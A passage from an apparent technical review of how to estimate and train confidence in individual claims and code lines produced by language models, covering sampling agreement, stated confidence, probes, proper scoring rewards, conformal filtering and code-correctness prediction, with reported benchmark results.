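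H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is 0 when all answers mean the same thing. Applied to whole biographies, it has the problem that no two samples have exactly the same meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found correlations with factuality of between −0.51 and −0.59 for three open models, compared with −0.72 to −0.78 for LUQ.

Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues adapted the method to long texts in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). A model splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model that wrote the text then answers each question several times without seeing that text. Each claim's uncertainty is the semantic entropy of these answers, averaged over its questions. On biographies by GPT-4, this ranked claims better overall than asking the model whether each claim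 was true.

For the Ramsgate claim, a question might be "In which English town did Van Gogh teach?" If all five answers are "Ramsgate", the entropy is 0 and the claim looks certain, even though four of the five biographies left it out. Asking directly helps with details that are true but rarely mentioned. It works less well when a question has several right answers. Van Gogh also taught in Isleworth, so four answers of "Ramsgate" and one of "Isleworth" would give an entropy of 0.50 even though both are correct.

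The wording of a question can also hide a mistake. A model could consistently answer a question that assumes Van Gogh taught in England, even if he never did. And if the model always answers "one" when asked how many paintings he sold, that consistency makes the misconception look certain too.

The number of answers grows with the number of claims. With three questions per claim and five answers per question, a page with 50 claims needs 750 short answers, plus the model calls needed to write the questions and group the answers.

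### Asking the model for a number

A model can write its confidence in each claim as it goes, which adds only a few tokens. It can also rate the claims afterwards, which takes a separate request for each unless they are rated together. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same claims. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing, when the model gave its confidence while splitting a text into claims, and between 0.62 and 0.75 when it rated them afterwards.

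Context helps with P(True). In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, showing the model each claim with its context improved the AUROC or left it unchanged in all nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3 8B on questions about varied topics, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.74. A claim taken out of its text can be ambiguous, and the context probably makes it clear who or what the claim is about.

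The confidence scores a model states can look well calibrated without helping to tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on sentences from Llama 3 8B before training it to report confidence. On WildHallu, a set of prompts on topics that chatbot users had asked about, simply prompting the model for scores gave a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.215 for LUQ. But the prompted scores had a rank correlation with factual accuracy of only 0.09, compared with 0.57 for LUQ. The model seems to have given most sentences similar scores near the average accuracy.

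Speed is the main argument for stated confidence. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to write a confidence score after every sentence finished 792 prompts about 20 times faster than LUQ. But the accuracy of stated confidence depends on this training. Without training on claim confidence, the model used by Liu and Wang had claim-level AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.69 on three sets of prompts.

A confidence number written by the model could in principle help with both difficult claims in the example. The model may have learned that the story about the single painting is a myth, and so give it a low number. It could also give the Ramsgate claim a high number even if it rarely mentions Ramsgate. But if the model has learned the myth as fact, it will give the myth a high number.

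### Probes that flag doubtful words

A probe reads the model's activations while it writes. In its simplest form, it turns the activation vector h at each token into a probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training finds the weights w and the constant b from labeled texts, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One such calculation per token takes very little compute, and a program can flag a word as soon as the model writes it.

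Oscar Obeso and colleagues used this approach in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They restricted the task to entities such as names, dates and citations, because these correspond to particular tokens, while a claim may be spread over a whole sentence. A model with web search labeled which entities in a set of long responses were fabricated, and the researchers trained probes on the labels. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The labeling was expensive, but the researchers could also use labels for one model's texts to train probes for other models.

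In the Van Gogh sentence, a probe of this kind would score "1853" and "Ramsgate". It may be less likely to flag "only one painting", which contains no invented name or date. A probe trained on all kinds of claims might do better. Its labels come from outside the model, so it could learn to catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the activations for such errors differ from those for correct claims.

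Probes need access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. They may also do worse on unfamiliar topics, as Alves and Vermeersch found with short answers. The comparisons of agreement, stated confidence and token probability described here don't include probes, so there is little evidence on how probes compare with CCP or closeness on the same claims.

### Comparisons on the same claims

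Jiang and colleagues tested most of the other methods on the same biographies. The table gives AUROCs with ten sampled texts per person.

| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number given while splitting the text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number given afterwards | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Closeness | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

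Agreement scores higher than any confidence the model reports about itself, and closeness scores slightly higher still. The ranking was similar for paragraphs on other subjects, where agreement scored 0.76 to 0.79 and closeness 0.78 to 0.81. With five samples instead of ten, the score for agreement fell by up to 0.03 and the score for closeness by about 0.01.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. First, GPT-4 Turbo checked the claims against Wikipedia, which tends to leave out minor details, as do the sampled biographies. True but obscure claims would then count as errors and also get low agreement. Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding people with short articles. Second, they estimated P(True) by sampling the model's verdict several times, which produces many ties. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* used the token probability of the verdict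 instead, and P(True) reached 0.75 on biographies even for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

That paper also shows that the advantage of agreement depends on the subject and the size of the model. The next table compares the AUROC of agreement with that of a 0-to-10 rating the model gave each claim. LongFact contains questions on 38 topics.

| Prompts | Model family | Agreement, small model | Rating, small model | Agreement, large model | Rating, large model |
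|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Biographies | Qwen2 (7B, 72B) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| LongFact | Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LongFact | Qwen2 (7B, 72B) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| WildHallu | Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| WildHallu | Qwen2 (7B, 72B) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

On two of the three sets, the larger models' ratings are as good as agreement and take far less computation. Agreement is clearly better only on biographies, the subject most of the older studies used, so its success there may be weaker evidence about long texts in general than it seems.

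Combining the two sources works better than either alone, probably because they fail on different claims. For Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 and the rating 0.80, while a weighted average had 0.87. The best method in the paper also lowers the confidence when the sources disagree. Its formula simplifies to

confidence = αA + (1 − α)B − γ(B − A)²

where A and B are the two scores, α is the weight on A and γ is a small constant. If the Ramsgate claim has an agreement of 0.2 and a rating of 0.9, equal weights give 0.55, and γ = 0.1 lowers this to 0.50. The penalty raised the AUROC on WildHallu from 0.87 to 0.88. Combining two sources of the same type, such as a rating and P(True), didn't improve calibration.

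### Evidence from newer models

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, also combine agreement with a second source:

confidence = α · agreement + (1 − α) · verification

Verification is the model's stated confidence in the claim for GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the average token probability for three small open models. The researchers choose α separately for each model, using questions kept out of the test. An answer with four claims takes about six calls, not counting the extra samples needed to measure agreement.

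The results don't show a general advantage for scoring claims separately. On TriviaQA, the method had a lower ECE than a single score for the whole answer in only two of five models. With agreement alone (α = 1), GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.006, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.765 to 0.623. The answers contained about three to five claims each, so the test is limited evidence for full pages.

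Abbasli and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o's ECE there was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for a recalibrated score of the whole answer. Most of the 0.412 must come from too little confidence in correct outputs, although the researchers attribute it to the model agreeing with itself on false claims. The reported score didn't use agreement at all (α = 0). The average error rate over all levels of coverage was 0.002, which is possible only if at most about 6% of the outputs were marked wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share.

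None of these comparisons covers the models that most people used in late 2026. Dentan and colleagues tested open models from families such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and the newest model Abbasli and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-R1. The ranking of methods may have changed. Stated ratings improved with size in the older models. Welch and colleagues found, using questions about images, that token probability can become less informative when a model reasons before it answers. CCP is calculated from the same probabilities, so it could have the same problem if a reasoning model chooses its facts before writing the final text.

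Agreement between samples is still a flawed measure of confidence for at least some newer models, because they repeat their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 often gave the same wrong answer each time it was asked one of SimpleQA's short questions. If it repeats itself as much in longer texts, resampling them will make many of its false claims look nearly certain.

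## Can a model learn to say only what it is confident of?

Most methods for scoring claims leave the model and its text unchanged. Developers can also train a model to attach accurate confidence to its claims or to leave out doubtful ones, or they can filter the claims after the model writes them.

### Why a squared-error reward favors the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For this to produce accurate confidence, stating the true probability has to earn more on average than stating any other number. Suppose a claim is true with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so on average it is

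p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated probability of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.

Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a true claim and ln(1 − q) for a false one, is also strictly proper but penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. When a claim is false, raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the squared penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Using the plain distance between confidence and outcome as the penalty is not proper, because a model can lower its average penalty by exaggerating its confidence. For the 70% claim, the penalty averages 0.42 if the model states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states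 1.

The derivation assumes the claim is fixed, but a model that writes its own text also chooses its claims. The leftover term p(1 − p) is smallest for claims that are almost certainly true or almost certainly false. "France is in Europe" with a confidence of 1 earns a perfect score, and so does "France is in Asia" with a confidence of 0. The reward therefore needs something else to keep the text informative.

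### Text that helps a reader forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, dealt with this by scoring a reader's forecast instead of the model's claims. They turned trivia questions into open requests for a paragraph on the subject. A reader then used only the paragraph to give each possible answer to the original question a probability, and the model's reward was

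reward = ln(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

If a paragraph gives the band Alt-J a 90% chance of being the right answer and Blur 5%, and the reader adopts those numbers, the model scores −0.11 when the answer is Alt-J and −3.0 when it is Blur. A paragraph of safe generalities scores badly because the reader can't get an answer from it.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs per request, had another language model merge them into one with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs. Then they used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, with small trained models standing in for the reader. These models assigned a probability to each candidate answer separately, so the reward penalized probabilities that didn't add up to 1.

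The main baseline was the same Llama model trained with a reward for correct answers alone. Band and colleagues report that their method gave readers much better calibrated forecasts than this baseline did, with equal or better accuracy. This held for human and simulated readers on TriviaQA, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Calibration error was similar to that of methods based on GPT-4, which was far more accurate, so a model doesn't need high accuracy to be well calibrated.

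### A number after every sentence

A phrase like "I am fairly sure" is awkward for a program to use. LoVeC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A sentence can be partly true, so a marking model with access to evidence gives it a factuality f between 0 and 1. With c as the stated number divided by 10, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

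f · ln c + (1 − f) · ln(1 − c)

The researchers compared two kinds of training, using about 5,600 examples from WildHallu. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of responses with identical sentences, one with the marker's scores and one with random wrong scores. A third model only learned to imitate the marker's scores.

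The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when each method scored a fixed text. The calibration error is a version of ECE that allows for partly correct sentences, and the correlation is the rank correlation between confidence and factuality. PopQA covers people, cities, films and other subjects. LUQ is the untrained method based on agreement between samples.

| Method | WildHallu error | WildHallu correlation | Biographies error | Biographies correlation | PopQA error | PopQA correlation |
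|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| Imitation only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 | 0.259 | 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 0.63 |

The GRPO and DPO models have far lower calibration errors than LUQ but rank sentences only slightly better. A recalibration curve fitted to LUQ's scores could probably close much of the calibration gap without training the language model. The trained models' clearer advantage is speed. On biographies that the DPO model wrote itself, averaging its confidence with LUQ's raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.73, so the two scores also complement each other.

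The choice of reward mattered most on fixed texts. On WildHallu, the calibration error with GRPO was 0.025 for the logarithmic reward, 0.087 for squared error and 0.108 for plain distance. When the models wrote their own texts, the errors were much closer together, at 0.082, 0.093 and 0.104.

LoVeC leaves false sentences in the text and relies on low confidence scores to flag them. Factuality on WildHallu was 0.72 before training and 0.73 to 0.74 after, and the average length stayed between 130 and 135 words. In a response about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, the model gave a false sentence about treating it with antibiotics a confidence of 2. In another, about the US Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, it gave a confidence of 8 to the false claim that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisers responsible for evaluating expert evidence. Later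 in that response, it correctly said that this was the trial judge's role, with a confidence of 10.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

In CURE, Liu and Wang's method, the model first reasons in writing about what it knows, then lists its claims with a confidence for each. The final answer uses only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8.

After learning the format from examples with corrected confidences, the model goes through reinforcement learning that rewards relevant, checkable claims that match its reasoning. The next stage trains calibration. From four responses to a prompt, the researchers take the one with the worst Brier score and have a larger model correct its confidences without changing its claims. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. The last stage rewards true claims with

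reward = Σ (zₖ − 0.6)

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is supported and 0 if not. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This reward acts on the words of the claims and leaves the confidence numbers alone.

It would be simpler to train accuracy and calibration together. Liu and Wang tried this with GRPO and a reward for each claim of

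z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε

where ε is the cost of adding a claim (0.6 in the formula above). About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. One reason is that most claims became true as training went on, so a high number was usually rewarded. If 84% of claims are true, a model that always states 0.84 has an average squared error of only 0.13, which leaves little to gain from telling claims apart. GRPO also compares whole responses that contain different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflect how many claims are true. The formula has another flaw. With ε at 0.6, a false claim marked 0 still earns 0.4, so the reward pays for including claims that the model should leave out.

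CURE and LoVeC report different results on how well GRPO teaches calibration. In CURE, training for calibration alone gave an AUROC of 0.602 with GRPO and 0.648 with DPO, while LoVeC's GRPO and DPO versions did about equally well. LoVeC's logarithmic reward may explain the difference by giving a stronger signal, but the papers also used different prompts, units of text and measures.

The next table gives CURE's results for Llama 3.1 8B. L2RF is a competing method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance without using confidence. FactBench is a set of prompts that tend to draw false claims from chatbots.

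| Prompts | L2RF accuracy | CURE accuracy | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The paper's headline figure of 39.9% better accuracy on biographies is a relative gain over L2RF. The absolute gain is 18.8 percentage points, and about a third of the claims are still wrong. The comparison is also not exact, because the L2RF figures come from that method's own paper, and because CURE supplies its own list of claims, whereas VeriScore has to extract them from the baselines' texts.

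Most of the gain on biographies came from the calibration stage, which raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%. The final stage, which directly rewards true claims, added only 1.2 points. Liu and Wang take this as evidence that modeling uncertainty helps a model write true claims. Better confidence estimates could also raise accuracy by letting the 0.8 threshold remove more false claims.

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, marks each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable before the model writes its answer. It trains on examples instead of using a scoring rule as a reward. To create the examples, a model answers questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads asking for explanations. VeriScore then checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to drop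 or soften anything that rests on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns from these examples to produce the reasoning, the marks and the rewritten answer in one pass. Smaller models then go through a second stage, in which a larger trained model corrects their token probabilities on text they write.

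To test whether the marks influence the answer, the researchers flipped them at random. Relabeling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. The more marks they flipped, the larger the effect. The marks therefore control how much the model writes, but the experiment measured length, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the extra text was false or that the missing text was true.

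Another test separates the effect of the marks from the effect of the rewritten answers. The score is F1@K, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Rewritten answers without marks | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Rewritten answers with marks | 73.1 | 71.8 |

More than half of Llama's gain came from imitating cleaner answers, without reliability marks. For Qwen3 14B, most of the gain came from the marks.

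### Filtering with a guarantee

None of these training methods guarantees how often the result will be free of errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) offers such a guarantee for any model without retraining it. The method splits each response into claims, gives each claim a confidence score and removes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning arbitrary scores into guarantees.

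The researcher collects responses to a set of calibration prompts and marks every claim as true or false. For each prompt, the researcher then finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose a response has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one at 0.6 is false. The threshold has to be just above 0.6, so the filter also removes the true claim at 0.4.

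With n calibration prompts and a target error rate of α, the threshold for new prompts is the k-th smallest of these n values, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 prompts and a target of 10%, k is 90. Nobody knows the threshold that the new prompt would need, but if all the prompts come from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 thresholds. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen threshold is high enough and everything left in the response is true.

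The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, so it isn't evidence that the scores are good. Poor scores only raise the threshold, which removes more true claims. A response can end up empty, and an empty response counts as correct.

The 90% is also an average over similar prompts, so the chance that a particular text is correct may be lower. Suppose 80% of prompts ask about famous people and 20% about obscure ones. If the filtered responses are fully correct 95% of the time for famous people and 70% for obscure ones, the average is still 90%. A user who asks only about obscure people would get errors in 30% of responses, three times the average rate. The 90% is also an average over random draws of the calibration prompts, so the rate for any one draw can be higher or lower. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their small datasets in half, the measured share of correct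 responses matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

They tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets and marking the claims themselves. A claim's confidence score was the number of times it appeared in five other responses. On biographies, only about a quarter of the original responses were fully correct. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct responses by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. The rise was similar on mathematics problems, where filtering removed only about a tenth of the claims.

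But removing steps from a derivation can leave it without a conclusion. In one example, GPT-4 got one of three powers of the imaginary unit i wrong, so their sum was wrong too. Removing the false statements leaves two correct powers but no answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues, 2025) applies the filter to a graph of which steps depend on which.

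Other refinements change the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto also derived a guarantee that only a chosen share of the claims is true, but found little benefit. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024), adapted the guarantee to the type of prompt. Their method can weaken the guarantee where a strict one would remove too much of the response.

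### What the gains cost

Lost content is the easiest drawback to measure. *Only Say What You Know* reports precision and recall separately, averaged over the same five sets of prompts. The figures below are for the first stage of training.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
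| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

Recall fell for all three Qwen models, though by less than precision rose. The second stage brought Qwen3 8B's recall back to 76.8%, with precision at 69.7%. But recall probably understates how much supported content was lost, because it stops at 100% once an answer has K supported claims. If K is 20, cutting an answer from 40 supported claims to 20 does not lower recall. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Refusing whole questions was much worse, cutting Qwen3 8B's combined score from 65.6 to 30.2.

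Liu and Wang found that raising CURE's confidence threshold after training increases accuracy but lowers recall. Raising the penalty for each claim during training from 0.6 to 1.0 made the model too cautious, which is unsurprising because at 1.0 even a true claim earns no net reward.

Vague claims that tell the reader little can still raise accuracy. On biographies, even the imitation stage of linguistic calibration produced more accurate claims than reinforcement learning aimed at correct answers, which Band and colleagues attribute to claims that are less precise but still count as correct. In their example about Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 designer, the model expressed certainty that he had a profound impact on the sport's cars but was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Neither statement is much use, because the first is vague and Byrne is South African.

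Vagueness is sometimes the right choice, however. One of CURE's training examples concerns police shootings at a Chicago factory in 1886, the day before the Haymarket Riot. It assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. If the sources disagree about the number, the second claim is better to keep. An accuracy score can't distinguish this from vagueness that only avoids risk, which LoVeC's checks of length, vocabulary and variety wouldn't reliably detect either.

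A model can also score well on calibration measures by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. Band and colleagues checked for this by plotting confidence against accuracy and found that their model used a wide range of confidences. Liu and Wang rely mainly on AUROC for the same reason. On biographies, though, CURE did slightly worse than the untrained model on both AUROC and ECE, which rose from 0.124 to 0.189.

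Training transfers unevenly to new subjects. LoVeC's training on WildHallu carried over well to biographies and PopQA for Llama 3 8B, but for Gemma 2 9B, the GRPO version's calibration error on PopQA was 0.181, higher than LUQ's 0.151. On TriviaQA's short questions, the trained Llama models had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71, compared with 0.73 for sampling agreement and 0.86 for a similar method trained on TriviaQA itself. CURE raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4%, but the trained model reached only 24.6% on biographies.

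Training a model to leave out doubtful claims doesn't give it new knowledge. On biographies, calibration-aware training raised Qwen3 8B's combined score from 39.9 to 49.6. Retrieved evidence alone raised the score to 84.4, and using both raised it to 88.2.

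## Can a model tell whether its code will pass the tests?

Checking an essay takes outside evidence, but running a program shows what it does. To score confidence in a model's code, researchers can therefore run several of its programs for the same problem and compare the results, as well as using the model's probabilities, statements and activations. Comparing results has worked well on short programming problems. Scores that don't use execution have often been only a little better than guessing, at least for small models.

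### Why likely tokens can make a wrong program

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval+. GPT-4o had to write a program that shifts the digits of a number to the right by a given number of places, or reverses them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. Its program had one wrong token, `>=` instead of `>`. As a result, shifting 12 by two places returns 21, when it should return 12.

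Averages of token probability hardly register a mistake like this. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and 99 of them have a probability of 0.98. At the comparison sign, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.6 and `>=` 0.4. The geometric means are

correct program: (0.98⁹⁹ × 0.6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.975

wrong program: (0.98⁹⁹ × 0.4)^(1/100) ≈ 0.971

The model was unsure about the sign, but the 99 easy tokens reduce the effect of that doubt on the score. Harmless choices can affect the score more. If the correct program also gives a variable an unusual name, to which the model assigned a probability of 0.05, its score drops to 0.947, below that of the wrong program. If the model is sure of the wrong sign, no score based on token probability will show the error.

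### Scores computed without running the code

An early study, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess et al., 2024), used the average token probability and the probability of the whole output as confidence scores for writing functions, completing lines and repairing faulty programs. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Platt scaling was enough to calibrate these scores on most of the tasks, but that on program repair it gave almost every output the same confidence.

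Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested many more scores on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. Six of the scores are computed from the prompt, before the model writes any code, and 17 from the finished program or from up to ten sampled programs. None requires running the code. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for some of these scores.

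| Score | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest first token, before writing | 0.530–0.690 | 0.460–0.610 |
| Average token probability of the program | 0.617–0.670 | 0.517–0.622 |
| Similar wording among sampled programs | 0.536–0.629 | 0.515–0.615 |
| Token probabilities combined across samples | 0.579–0.628 | 0.565–0.696 |
| Verdict of a model acting as judge | 0.507–0.601 | 0.522–0.631 |

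For each combination of model and problem set, the best of the 17 scores had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. Even these figures are flattering, because they pick the winner after the results are known. A different score won in different settings, so a developer couldn't have chosen the right one in advance. The scores computed before writing mostly reached between 0.52 and 0.62. (Anthropic's 2022 models did better at predicting which Python functions they would get right, but only after training to make such predictions.)

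The average token probability was high whether or not a program passed. On HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder's tokens had an average probability of 0.947 in passing programs and 0.935 in failing ones, the largest gap of the four models. The gap was wider for the least likely tenth of the tokens (0.619 against 0.559), but the scores of passing and failing programs still overlapped.

Accepting only the programs with the highest confidence scores had mixed results. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 46% to 66% when Rathnasuriya and Yang kept the top tenth. OpenCoder, the most accurate model, stayed at 71% with the top tenth and fell to 67% with the top quarter. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use many software libraries, neither CodeLlama nor Qwen2.5-Coder had any passing programs in its top tenth.

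That last result may have an unusual cause. Qwen2.5-Coder passed only 8% of the BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-Coder, although the two were about equally good on the other problem sets. Some of Qwen2.5-Coder's failures could be incomplete or repetitive outputs, which are easy to predict token by token. Filtering out such outputs might remove many of the failures given high confidence.

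Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but no more useful. To show this, Rathnasuriya and Yang report the Brier skill score, which compares a model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives every program the same confidence, the pass rate r:

skill = 1 − Brier / (r(1 − r))

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always forecasting the pass rate. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of the average token probability from 0.459 to 0.248. But always forecasting the pass rate of 0.46 also scores 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248, so the skill score was only about 0.001. The highest skill score for any combination of model, confidence measure and recalibration method was 0.041.

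Instruction tuning made the models more confident in their failing programs. OpenCoder's average confidence in these programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, while its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failures also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.439 to 0.565. A developer who sets a confidence threshold for one version of a model therefore has to retest that threshold on the next version.

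A model's activations may contain more information about whether its code is correct than its token probabilities do. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the activations for failing programs spread over more dimensions than those for passing programs in many middle and later layers. They didn't test whether this difference could predict failure in a new program. However, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five methods and found that scores needing only one pass through the model correlated weakly with correctness, even when they came from probes for semantic entropy. Small models' stated confidence was also unreliable.

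These results may not apply to the strongest models. Rathnasuriya and Yang chose small open models because they needed access to token probabilities and activations, and they leave open whether larger proprietary models behave the same way. GPT-4o is larger, though still much weaker than the models of late 2026, and tests on it suggest that its stated confidence can be informative when the problems are easy.

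### Which lines need changing?

Gros and Devanbu measured confidence line by line in programs by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, because a programmer reviewing a long program needs to know where to look. To label the lines, they had two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, repair each failing program with as few changes as possible. They kept the smallest repair that passed all the tests. If none passed, they used a reference solution when there was one. They counted a line as correct if the repair left it unchanged.

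The table gives AUROCs for four sources of confidence in GPT-4o's lines of code. The first is the probability of the least likely token in the line. For the second, GPT-4o wrote five more programs, and each token's confidence was the share of them that kept it. The third is stated confidence, a number that GPT-4o gave for each line afterwards. The fourth is a probe on the activations of a small Qwen model reading GPT-4o's code. GPT-4o's own activations are not public, so the probe does not test self-assessment.

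| Source of confidence | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with five other programs | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the other three sets | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

LiveCodeBench contains harder, competition-style problems, and RepoCod tests models on writing functions from real GitHub projects. GPT-4o's stated confidence scored an excellent 0.94 on HumanEval+, but only 24 programs there needed repair, so the score rests on few errors. On RepoCod, the most realistic set, stated confidence was much weaker and agreement was the best method. After Platt scaling, the skill scores there were 0.19 for agreement, 0.08 for the probe and 0.03 for stated confidence.

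The probe's performance depended heavily on training with similar problems. When its training data included all four sets, its AUROC over all lines was 0.76. Some of what it learned was general, though, because a probe trained only on code reached 0.72 at detecting false answers in ordinary language.

The figures probably overstate how well these methods would guide a reviewer. The AUROCs pool lines from all programs, so they may partly reflect differences between programs. Gros and Devanbu also had to drop failing programs that neither model could repair and that had no reference solution. For GPT-4o, this removed 401 of the 694 failures on LiveCodeBench, probably including many of the worst ones.

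Lin and colleagues studied revisions of existing code, where most tokens are copied from the original. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on fixing bugs, fixing security flaws and responding to reviewers' comments. The score that worked best was the probability of the least likely token in the whole revision, rather than the average over all tokens. In the example with the comparison sign, this score is 0.6 for the correct program and 0.4 for the wrong one, while the averages are 0.975 and 0.971.

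On bug fixes, the lowest token probability gave calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.08 after Platt scaling, with confidences spread over at least half the range from 0 to 1. The average token probability often had a similarly low error, but only because nearly all its confidences were close to the base rate. For five of the 14 models, all the confidences from the average fell in a single bin.

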